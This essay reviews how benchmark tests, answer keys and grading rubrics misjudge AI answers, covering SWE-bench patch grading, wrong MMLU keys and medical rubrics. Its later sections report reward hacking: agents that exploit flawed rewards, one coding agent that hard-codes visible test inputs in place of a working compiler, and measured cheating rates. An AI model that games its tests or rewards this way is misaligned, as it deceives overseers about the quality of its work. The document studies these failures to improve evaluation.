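Tests aimed at specific mistakes helped more than tests that only ran more of the code. The first batch of new tests rejected at least one patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for unused lines raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at the deliberately wrong fixes raised it to 251. A test can run a line of code without checking its result, or can use inputs that don't reveal the error. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ReLU, a function that returns zero for every negative number. If all the test inputs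 are negative, a program that always returns zero passes. Zhu and colleagues found that incomplete testing with generated inputs inflated scores by 31 percentage points on KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors.

### Catching more errors and rejecting more valid work

The new tests in *SWE-ABS* could also be too strict. GPT-5 had seen the developer's fix. Yu and colleagues had included steps to remove requirements specific to that fix, but when they inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they still found 53 whose new tests had such requirements. They revised or removed these before counting the 2,184 rejections.

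Without the 53 tasks, the stronger tests reject 1,683 patches, so those tasks account for 501 rejections even after correction. That is about nine per task, compared with fewer than four per task elsewhere. Agents may make more mistakes on those tasks, or some overly strict checks may have remained. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests. Yu and colleagues do not report the share of valid patches that the stronger tests reject, which is a different quantity.

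Wu and colleagues also explain why adding tests carries this risk. If the patches stay the same and each must pass every test, a new test can only leave the set of accepted patches unchanged or shrink it. Adding tests can therefore remove false passes but can never repair a false fail. Loosening or deleting tests has the opposite effect. Suppose that 60 patches out of 100 are valid:

| Tests | Valid patches accepted | Defective patches accepted | False fails | False passes | Pass rate |
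|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 74% |
| With added tests | 50 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 58% |
| With loosened tests | 58 | 28 | 2 | 28 | 86% |

Here, the added tests reduce total errors from 26 to 18, but four more valid patches fail. Someone who sees only that the pass rate fell by 16 points can't tell how much of the drop comes from catching defects. A weighted rubric would make this trade-off less severe.

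It is often unclear whether a rejected patch is defective. Wu and colleagues discuss PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which a patch and the developer's fix behave differently. It found suspicious differences in 260 of 877 patches that had passed their tests. Reviewers examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Some differences involve inputs for which the description doesn't specify the right result, so adding a test for such an input would make the developer's choice a requirement.

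To measure the effect of loosening tests, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the tests of the flagged tasks on SWE-bench Verified to accept other reasonable fixes. The edited tests still had to accept the developer's fix and the agents' passing patches, and reject the old code. Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 patches that had originally failed tests for the issue but no regression tests, and 61% passed.

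Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original test was sound. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected were false passes, because they fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered.

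When Claude Opus 5.5 was allowed to leave the tests alone, it did so for all 79 of these tasks. Under the same prompt, and without seeing the judges' findings, it loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks. This supports the judges' decisions, but less than an independent check would, because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges.

If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would pass 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, a gain of about 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the scores of a top-30 group by 14.6 points on average. Both corrections are inexact, but together they suggest that SWE-bench Verified scores contain large errors in both directions that partly cancel out.

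Better tests can reduce both errors at once. Datacurve compared the tests in its newer benchmark, DeepSWE, with those in SWE-Bench Pro, using 30 randomly chosen tasks from each. A language model judged whether each patch solved its task. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the Pro tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and its judge may have made mistakes. But a difference is plausible because, according to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, Datacurve wrote the DeepSWE tests by hand to check observable behavior rather than a particular implementation.

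### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers may not want a patch even if it fixes the issue. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, compared test results with maintainers' opinions. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

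The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Because maintainers' decisions vary this much, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have merged about half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches were false passes by any standard, because they did not fix the issue or broke unrelated code. Maintainers rejected others for poor quality, such as verbose code or a style that didn't fit the project. Those are false passes only if the task was to write code that the project would accept, since a clumsy patch can still fix a bug. The maintainers found all of these faults by reading the patches, so the study is evidence about omitted criteria, not about errors beyond the test authors' understanding. METR also notes that the models had only one attempt,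 whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

An earlier study gives more detail on what the tests left out. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large, well-maintained projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests:

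| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests tended to have a working core function, but passing had little relation to the other qualities. Four patches are too few for firm conclusions. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch acceptable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original developers needed for the whole task.

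METR's 2026 study found little sign of false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This need not conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's 61%, which covers only tasks already flagged as overspecified. With only 27 issues, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. Maintainers were also deciding what to merge, so they may have refused working patches that didn't suit the project. They refused about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted.

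## How the gap changes as models outgrow the rubric's authors

The tests in SWE-bench Verified have not changed since 2024, but models have improved a great deal. Tests that reject valid patches made little difference to the scores of weak models, which failed most tasks anyway. For a model that can solve nearly every task, these tests may cause most of the remaining failures. Someone who read only those failures might wrongly conclude that the benchmark was getting worse.

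People who say that the gap between rubrics and models is growing can mean any of three things:

- The rubric, and not the model, causes a larger share of the recorded failures.
- The rubric gives the wrong grade to a larger share of all answers.
- Training on the rubric exploits its omissions more heavily.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The rubric's share of the failures can even rise while its share of wrong grades falls.

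### Why the failure share rises by itself

Suppose a model gives valid answers to a share $p$ of tasks, and the rubric rejects a share $b$ of valid answers. Suppose also that the rubric fails every defective answer. The recorded failures are then the defective answers, $1-p$, plus the rejected valid ones, $bp$. The rubric's share of the failures is

$$\frac{bp}{1-p+bp}.$$

With $b$ fixed at 0.1, 1,000 answers would give these results:

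| Valid answers | Valid answers rejected | Defective answers | Recorded failures | Share caused by the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 500 | 550 | 9% |
| 900 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 990 | 99 | 10 | 109 | 91% |

The rubric rejects one valid answer in ten in every row. These wrong rejections make up a growing share of the recorded failures because the model makes fewer real mistakes, so a growing share does not prove that the rubric is getting worse. Wrong rejections outnumber real failures once $p$ exceeds $1/(1+b)$, which is about 91% here. The recorded score can never exceed 90%, even if every answer is valid.

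A real rubric also passes some defective answers. If it passes a quarter of them, the number of wrong grades in 1,000 falls from 175 to 115 and then to about 102 as the model improves. Over the same range, the share of failed answers that are actually valid rises from 12% to 55% and then to 93%. The share of passing answers that are defective falls from 22% to 3% and then to 0.3%.

The rubric itself gets worse only if $b$ or the share of defective answers that pass rises. Novel solutions could raise $b$. Suppose the rubric rejects 5% of the valid answers that use methods its author expected and 50% of those that use other methods. If a model uses only expected methods, $b$ is 5%. If a tenth of its valid answers use other methods, $b$ is 9.5%, and if two fifths do, $b$ is 23%.

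To show that rubrics reject a larger share of a stronger model's valid answers, researchers would have to give a weaker and a stronger model the same tasks, establish which answers are valid without using the rubric, and then compare how many of each model's valid answers the rubric rejects, as a share. The comparison should include only tasks that both models solve, because a stronger model also solves harder tasks, and the rubrics for those may be worse. If novelty is the cause, the extra rejections should fall mainly on methods that the rubric's author did not expect.

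### Answer keys that every model contradicts

The clearest evidence about the failure share comes from multiple-choice tests, where the answer key works like a rubric with one criterion. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a study of MMLU, a widely used set of academic questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key.

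Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes. The answer key was wrong in all of them, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the second, experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had chosen. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an earlier expert review, had found 34 of the 63 errors.

One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer key marks "both fall" as correct. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports. Any economics teacher could have corrected this. The 2024 review describes other MMLU errors just as ordinary, such as a key that lists C where the original source has B. Models could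 expose these mistakes once they made few enough of their own for the bad keys to stand out, even without surpassing the question writers.

Medical questions show a similar concentration. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing any other model's answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend the key against each objection. An objection survived for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 tested models had missed, 60 of the 445 that divided the four leading models, and none of the 60 sampled questions that all 12 had answered correctly. Models did all the reviewing, so clinicians might disagree with some of the results.

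Removing the 125 disputed questions raised every model's accuracy by only two to three points and barely changed the ranking. Bad answer keys can therefore cause most of the failures on the hardest questions and still have little effect on how models compare.

The same arithmetic applies to judges. In a check of *ShellBench*, annotators graded a sample of criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. They confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so a fifth of the recorded fails were wrong. But the judge rejected only 16 of the 202 criteria that the annotators considered met, or 8%. These errors came from how the judge applied the rubrics, not from the rubrics themselves. The sample was also balanced by verdict, so the figures do not describe the whole benchmark.

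Developers who want a hard benchmark can concentrate rubric faults by accident. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) keeps a clinical task only if three frontier models average below 0.60 on its rubric. Suppose frontier models answer 900 of 1,000 candidate tasks well, and 5% of the rubrics reject every answer, with these faults equally common among tasks the models answer well and poorly. A developer who keeps only the low-scoring tasks has 145 left. These include all 50 tasks with faulty rubrics, whose share rises from 5% to about a third. The clinical study had a second clinician review each rubric for missing criteria and other problems, which reduces this risk.

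A rubric is also easier to repair when its errors cause a larger share of the failures. In the table above, an auditor who reads failures at random has to read 11 to find one rubric error when the model solves half of the tasks, but only about 1.1 when it solves 99%. Strong models are therefore useful for finding false fails, but reading failures can't reveal false passes.

Waiting for models to agree also misses many wrong keys. The 2024 review had corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison, but all 12 models agreed on an answer other than the original key for only 34 of them.

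Agreement among models is weak evidence on questions they find difficult. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers to a medical question often agreed, and 13–22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three ordinary benchmarks. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79% were wrong. Some of those may be errors in the answer key, but an auditor who always trusted the models would replace many correct answers in the key with wrong ones.

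### What physicians could add to newer answers

The share of wrong grades is harder to study, because someone has to judge answers independently of the rubric. If experts can no longer improve a model's answers, they may also have trouble writing criteria that separate its good answers from its bad ones.

OpenAI's HealthBench team tested whether physicians could improve on its models' answers. Physicians responded to HealthBench conversations, some on their own and some with model answers they could edit or ignore, and the team graded everything with the HealthBench rubrics. Physicians who worked alone scored lower than the models. Those who saw answers from September 2024 models improved on them, but those who saw answers from April 2025 models did not.

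This is some of the most direct evidence that models caught up with the kind of people who write rubrics. But an edit counted as an improvement only if it raised the rubric score. A physician who deleted a false claim that no criterion covered would gain no points, and one who cut a long answer to the length a worried patient might read could lose points for missing content. Physicians may have had nothing to add, or they may have added things the rubrics don't measure.

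Writing a better answer is also a different skill from recognizing a fault in one. The clinicians who reviewed Farrow and colleagues' inserted errors mostly agreed that the errors mattered, even though the answers came from o3, one of the newer models. Experts can also recognize merits that a rubric doesn't credit. For *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians edited model-written rubrics for hospital cases while looking at a model's answer. They added 30 criteria, and in 25 cases the answer that prompted the new criterion already met it.

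### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric may also lose accuracy because better answers differ in less obvious ways. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for 1,000 prompts from the prompts alone. They tested how often the rubric scores predicted which of two answers a judge model preferred overall. The rubrics were right 66.2% of the time for pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base, which lacks the later training that teaches a model to be a good assistant, but only 40.3% of the time for pairs written by the finished Qwen3-8B.

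Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error, so an accuracy of 40.3% could reflect many ties and few reversals, and doesn't necessarily mean the rubric did worse than a coin toss. If 30 pairs in 100 tied and the rubric scores ordered 40 of the other 70 correctly, the accuracy would be 40%.

Any judge also finds it harder to rank two good answers than two mediocre ones. To test whether missing criteria were part of the problem, the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise each rubric after comparing two answers from stronger models. Using one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised accuracy on the Qwen3-8B answers only to 42.2%, while one pair from the better Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 45.8%, and four Pro pairs raised it to 49.2%. On the weaker answers, four pairs raised accuracy only from 66.2% to 68.9%.

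One revision concerned a patient with serious symptoms. Two answers had tied under the original rubric, which left out an important step. The new criterion required the answer to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did. However, almost any added criterion would produce part of the gain in accuracy, since even a random one would break some ties, half of them correctly.

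These rubrics lost accuracy on better answers even though their author, GPT-4.1, was probably more capable than either Qwen model. The study shows that a fixed author has more difficulty as the answers improve, but not what happens once the answers are better than the author's own.

A single criterion can also hide small differences between answers. A criterion is saturated when every sampled answer meets it. All eight answers to a medical question might meet "advises follow-up", even if one just tells the patient to see a doctor and another explains which doctor and how soon. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often sampled answers all met or all failed a criterion while training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with model-written rubrics. All of them met the criterion in 35.7% of observations, and none did in another 25.2%. In both cases the criterion could not affect training, because the method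 rewards only differences among answers to the same question.

An independent judge model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on each criterion and found differences in 71% of the saturated ones. This counts any difference, however small, and no expert checked the scores. Splitting saturated criteria into narrower ones slightly raised the reward's agreement with the independent judge, from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffling the new criteria as a control lowered agreement to 53.6%, so the improvement did not come merely from having more criteria.

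The share of criteria that were either saturated or met by no answer stayed at 59–61% throughout training, although one would expect more saturation as a model gets better. Saturation could still have risen if the share of criteria met by no answer fell, and 200 steps of training on a 4-billion-parameter model is a small change in capability. The criteria that no answer met were not necessarily difficult, since the share of answers that met such a criterion rose from 1.1% to 91.3% when the researchers stated it in the prompt.

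Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics caught fewer inserted mistakes in o3's answers than in a weaker model's, partly because o3's answers were longer. This is the best evidence that rubrics miss more errors as models improve.

### Why mistakes near the top matter most in training

An inability to rank the best answers does little harm to a benchmark meant to catch bad ones. In training it matters more, and *Chasing the Tail* includes a theorem that explains why. Rank all the answers a policy might give from 0 to 1 by rubric score, and let $t(u)$ be the true quality, also from 0 to 1, of the answer at rank $u$. Training raises the rubric score but pays a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets training go further. If quality is evenly spread at the start, the average quality after training is

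$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives more weight to answers that the rubric ranks higher. The top tenth of answers gets 15% of the total weight when $\beta$ is 1 and 63% when $\beta$ is 0.1. How far training moves the policy, on the usual measure of distance, depends only on $\beta$, not on whether the rubric ranks answers correctly.

The formula gives the following averages for a perfect rubric, a rubric that reverses the order of the better half of the answers, and a rubric that reverses the order of the worse half. The average before training is 0.50.

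| $\beta$ | Perfect rubric | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Training on a rubric that mixes up good and excellent answers improves the policy at first, but further training undoes nearly all of the improvement. Mixing up bad and terrible answers does almost no harm once training has moved the policy toward good answers.

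The theorem assumes that each level of quality has exactly one rubric score, so it has no ties, but real rubrics produce many. It also doesn't show that rubrics go wrong near the top. Still, the training experiments are consistent with it. On medical questions, a policy trained with the original rubrics began to lose comparisons with a reference model after about 60 steps, even as its reward kept rising. With rubrics revised on several strong and varied answers, the decline began only after about 160 steps.

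### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Researchers were asking whether more capable systems exploit flawed rewards more before rubric-based training existed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and compared agents whose parameter counts differed by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. For five of the nine rewards, larger agents earned more of the flawed reward but did worse by the true one.

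In the traffic setting, the true goal was a short average commute, but one flawed reward measured average speed. Small agents learned to merge smoothly onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 meters per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 28, the average is 26.6, even though the waiting car never completes its commute.

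This change of behavior was sudden. Pan and colleagues found such jumps for four of the rewards, and they point out that extending the trend from smaller agents would not have predicted them. One of the four, the epidemic reward, counted health and economic costs but left out political cost, and a larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection.

In the Atari setting, though, larger agents did better on both the true reward, which was the game score, and one of the flawed rewards, which was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, because they flew better and survived longer. The agents also had no information about their designers' intentions beyond the reward, whereas a language model is trained on a lot of text about what people want.

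Later results for language models are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models on coding tasks with an exploitable evaluator. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a hack rate of 0.08, while base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended at 0.45 to 0.50. This matches the 2022 pattern, although all of these models are small by current standards.

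Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SpecBench*, where the gap shrank as models became more capable. They gave coding agents 30 specifications, for programs ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, and added no new requirements. Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but agents with stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates never reached zero.

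Longer programs had much larger differences. The largest was 21 percentage points among programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those of over 25,000. Instead of a working compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of the visible tests' inputs. People give stronger models longer tasks, so in practice the added length could offset an improvement in the model. However, Zhao and colleagues did not train the models on the tests. Their agents only revised programs until the tests passed, which may encourage less exploitation than training does.

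A model's training may affect how often it cheats more than its capability does. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents tools and opportunities to cheat, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never cheated. GPT-4o completed 79.5% and cheated 0.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest cheating rate, 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, compares that rate with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. The review does not infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons.

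These studies concern tests and simulated rewards. The closest result for rubrics comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who saw exploitation of a weak judge rise by about the same amount in policies of three sizes. Omissions may also do less damage than wrong criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, cites an experiment in which incomplete rubrics made a trained policy only gradually worse, while rubrics with negated criteria cut its score from 23.4 to 2.9.

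A more capable policy can find more ways to exploit an omission, but it has less need to because it can often do the work properly. That ability helps less when the rubric rewards padding, as the medical rubrics did, because padding raises the score of even an excellent answer.

### Human rubrics still help strong judges

If people were no longer able to describe a good answer, their rubrics should do little for a strong judge. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers for which earlier benchmarks had recorded people's preferences. Annotators wrote short rubrics, mostly of four to six yes/no checks, from the instruction alone. Seven judge models then chose the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human one. Their accuracy was as follows:

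| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain over its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

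The human rubrics added about 26 points on average and helped the strongest judges nearly as much as the weakest. GPT-4o-mini with a human rubric beat Gemini-3-Pro with its own rubric by 13 points. Even a small part of a human rubric was useful. With only two of the human criteria, Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4% of the time.

One instruction was to write Java code that converts database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so and define a smaller scope. A model-written rubric instead required a particular software library and a complete converter. It therefore rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything, which are the two kinds of error that people attribute to human authors.

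Some of the advantage comes from how the benchmark works. The correct choice is the one people preferred, which makes it easier for human authors to describe. The researchers also selected pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning was flawed. This is why several judges without a rubric did worse than chance. The judges varied in strength, but the answers stayed the same. The results are good evidence that people can still tell strong judges what matters in ordinary answers, but the benchmark contains no answers that the rubric authors would have struggled to understand.

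Human direction still helped with harder material in October 2026. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a research agent build benchmarks for other agents, including the tasks and grading criteria. When the agent worked alone, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on its benchmark, which was therefore nearly useless for measuring progress. With one sentence of human direction, the agent built a test of whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections, and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1. When the agent was given detailed instructions and a selected list of sources, it built a test of the same kind on which Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9.

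A low score could also come from faulty grading. Li and colleagues warn that a broken task, an impossible requirement and a badly specified grader all lower scores in the same way. They had a judge model check each benchmark for such faults, but it was the same model that had built the benchmark. Each benchmark also had only ten tasks. They expect the advantage of human direction to change as models become more powerful.

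### Author and model have not varied separately

No published study appears to vary the capabilities of the rubric author and the evaluated model independently while measuring the rubric's errors against an outside standard. *Chasing the Tail* varies the model that wrote the answers but keeps the rubric author fixed.

Other studies vary the model that writes the rubrics. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) had three generations of a Qwen model write rubrics for the fixed answers in RubricBench. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote rubrics and judged answers with a stronger one, and found no significant benefit for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The researchers suspect that their training method hid the difference because it used only the best and worst answers.

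*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) pairs a weak supervisor with a stronger model, but the supervisor comments on each answer after reading it, which avoids the main limitation of a rubric written in advance.

Changing only the rubric author or only the evaluated model can't separate the effect of a capability gap from ordinary difficulty. Suppose a weak author's rubrics misgrade 10% of a weak model's answers and 20% of a strong model's. The increase might come from the gap, or the strong model's answers might be harder for anyone to grade. If a strong author's rubrics misgraded 8% and 18% of the same answers, harder grading would fit the results, since the error rate rose by ten points with either author. If the strong author's rubrics misgraded only 8% and 9%, the weak author's lack of capability would be the more likely cause.

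## Writing criteria that leave room for the unforeseen

Suppose the tenant who has ten days to contest an eviction notice gets advice to reply within that time, file the reply through the court's website, keep copies of all letters, and skip the hearing because a tenant who has replied doesn't need to attend. Filing online is valid, but the rubric's author knew only about the paper form. The advice about the hearing is wrong and could lose the tenant the case.

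The answer earns 9 points for the deadline and 2 for keeping copies, but not the 5 for naming the form, so it scores 11/16, or 0.69. It loses points for the valid alternative but none for the serious error. A rubric author who suspects such answers will come can word criteria more broadly, penalize more faults or change how the verdicts combine into a score.

### Criteria on results

The author could replace "names the form to file" with "explains a way of filing the reply that the court accepts". The new criterion covers the website and any other valid method, including ones the author hasn't heard of. But it also raises the answer's score to 16/16, even though the answer still gives the tenant dangerous advice. Rewording a criterion can prevent a false fail, but it does nothing about an error that no criterion covers.

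The new wording also makes the judge's work harder, because the judge now has to know or look up what the court accepts instead of just checking whether the answer names a particular form. This matters most when the evaluated model is more capable than both the author and the judge. They can still apply "Each total updates when the sales figures change" by changing a figure and looking, but they can't apply "The argument is sound" if neither of them can follow the argument.

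In some fields, experts also disagree about the right result. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, reviews how people and models grade law exams, where two opposite conclusions can both be defensible. German examination law forbids marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. A criterion that rewards only the result breaks this rule and encourages guessing. Nagl recommends giving credit for the argument instead: stating the legal requirement, applying it to the facts and weighing the reasons on each side.

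Even then, an unexpected answer can be hard to score. Suppose an exam gives 4 points for deciding whether a contract exists and 6 for deciding whether the seller broke it. A student who argues convincingly that there is no contract has no reason to answer the second question. Marking the student out of 10 penalizes a legitimate answer, but marking out of 4 gives full marks for less work. Nagl proposes that the examiner write a separate path for each alternative they can foresee, with a rule for its total, and review any answer that fits no path. This works if the examiner understands the answer. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on defensible alternatives.

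### A general criterion and more penalties

To catch the advice about the hearing, the author could add "contains any other serious error" to the original rubric with a weight of −8. If the judge notices the error, the answer's score falls from 0.69 to 3/16, or 0.19. If the judge doesn't know that tenants must attend, the score stays at 0.69. In Farrow and colleagues' study, general criteria were little help in catching inserted medical errors.

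The legal studies that Nagl reviews suggest that general criteria need to be paired with case-specific material, such as a reference solution. When open models graded German criminal-law exams with no sample solution or rubric, their grades barely correlated with human grades. Another model judge applied ten general criteria with a reference solution for each case, and its grades correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. It disagreed with them most about presentation and about results reached by reasoning that differed from the reference. The reference made the general criteria usable, but it also brought back some of the bias against unforeseen solutions.

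A general criterion can also reward unforeseen merits. Nagl suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for things such as an unexpected but sound solution, and requiring a written reason for each award. The cap limits the damage from a careless or biased judge, but an answer whose whole approach is new can recover only a tenth of the points this way.

Specific penalties are easier to apply, and rubrics usually have few of them, as the medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study did. But each one covers only a fault that the author thought of. They can also hurt good answers, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, found when GPT-5.4 scored answers to legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers to three intended levels of quality, and the rubrics deducted points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material:

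| Intended quality | Average points earned | Average points deducted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The better answers earned more points but also lost more, which erased their lead. They were also longer, so they had more room for faults, whether real or wrongly perceived. GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on 37% of tasks with the deductions and 83% without them. When lawyers applied the same rubrics, removing the deductions raised the figure only from 57% to 63%, which suggests that part of the problem was how the model applied the penalties.

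### Making a critical criterion impossible to offset

Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a missing deadline with easier points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics to prevent this. Before training, a model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medical triage, the stages are ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if every criterion in it holds:

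$$\text{score}=\frac{W_1 g_1+W_2 g_2+\dots+W_K g_K}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_K}$$

$K$ is the number of groups, and $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in group $k$. $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets all of the group's criteria and avoids all of its listed faults, and 0 otherwise. The model also rewrites each group as one description that ends with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all of the group's credit.

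For the tenant, the deadline (9) and the form (5) could make up one group worth 14 points, earned only when both are right. Suppose a policy gives the right deadline 20% of the time and names the form 90% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, a ten-percentage-point improvement adds 0.5 points on average for the form and 0.9 for the deadline. With grouping, these gains become 0.28 and 1.26, which creates a much stronger incentive to improve on the deadline.

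The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with several versions of the reward. They measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that played no part in training. Both are out of 100:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
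| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the scoring rule recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness without lowering coverage, while shorter answers recovered almost none. For example, in response to "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on a weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The policy trained on protocol-level rubrics wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

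In medicine, a judge that read the whole list and gave one overall rating did as well as strict grouping. In science, though, rewriting the criteria into groups recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while every version that left the criteria ungrouped or unrewritten recovered at most 3.2.

Every policy in the table still ended well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The score is still a sum over groups, so a policy can make up for one failed group by passing others, and extra material still raises the score. A model did all the scoring, and the measure of appropriateness is itself a list of criteria, so it also misses any fault not on that list. In two other comparisons that used no rubric, the judges disagreed about whether the policy trained on protocol-level rubrics was better than the untrained one. The policies had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment provides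 little evidence about models that are more capable than the rubric's author.

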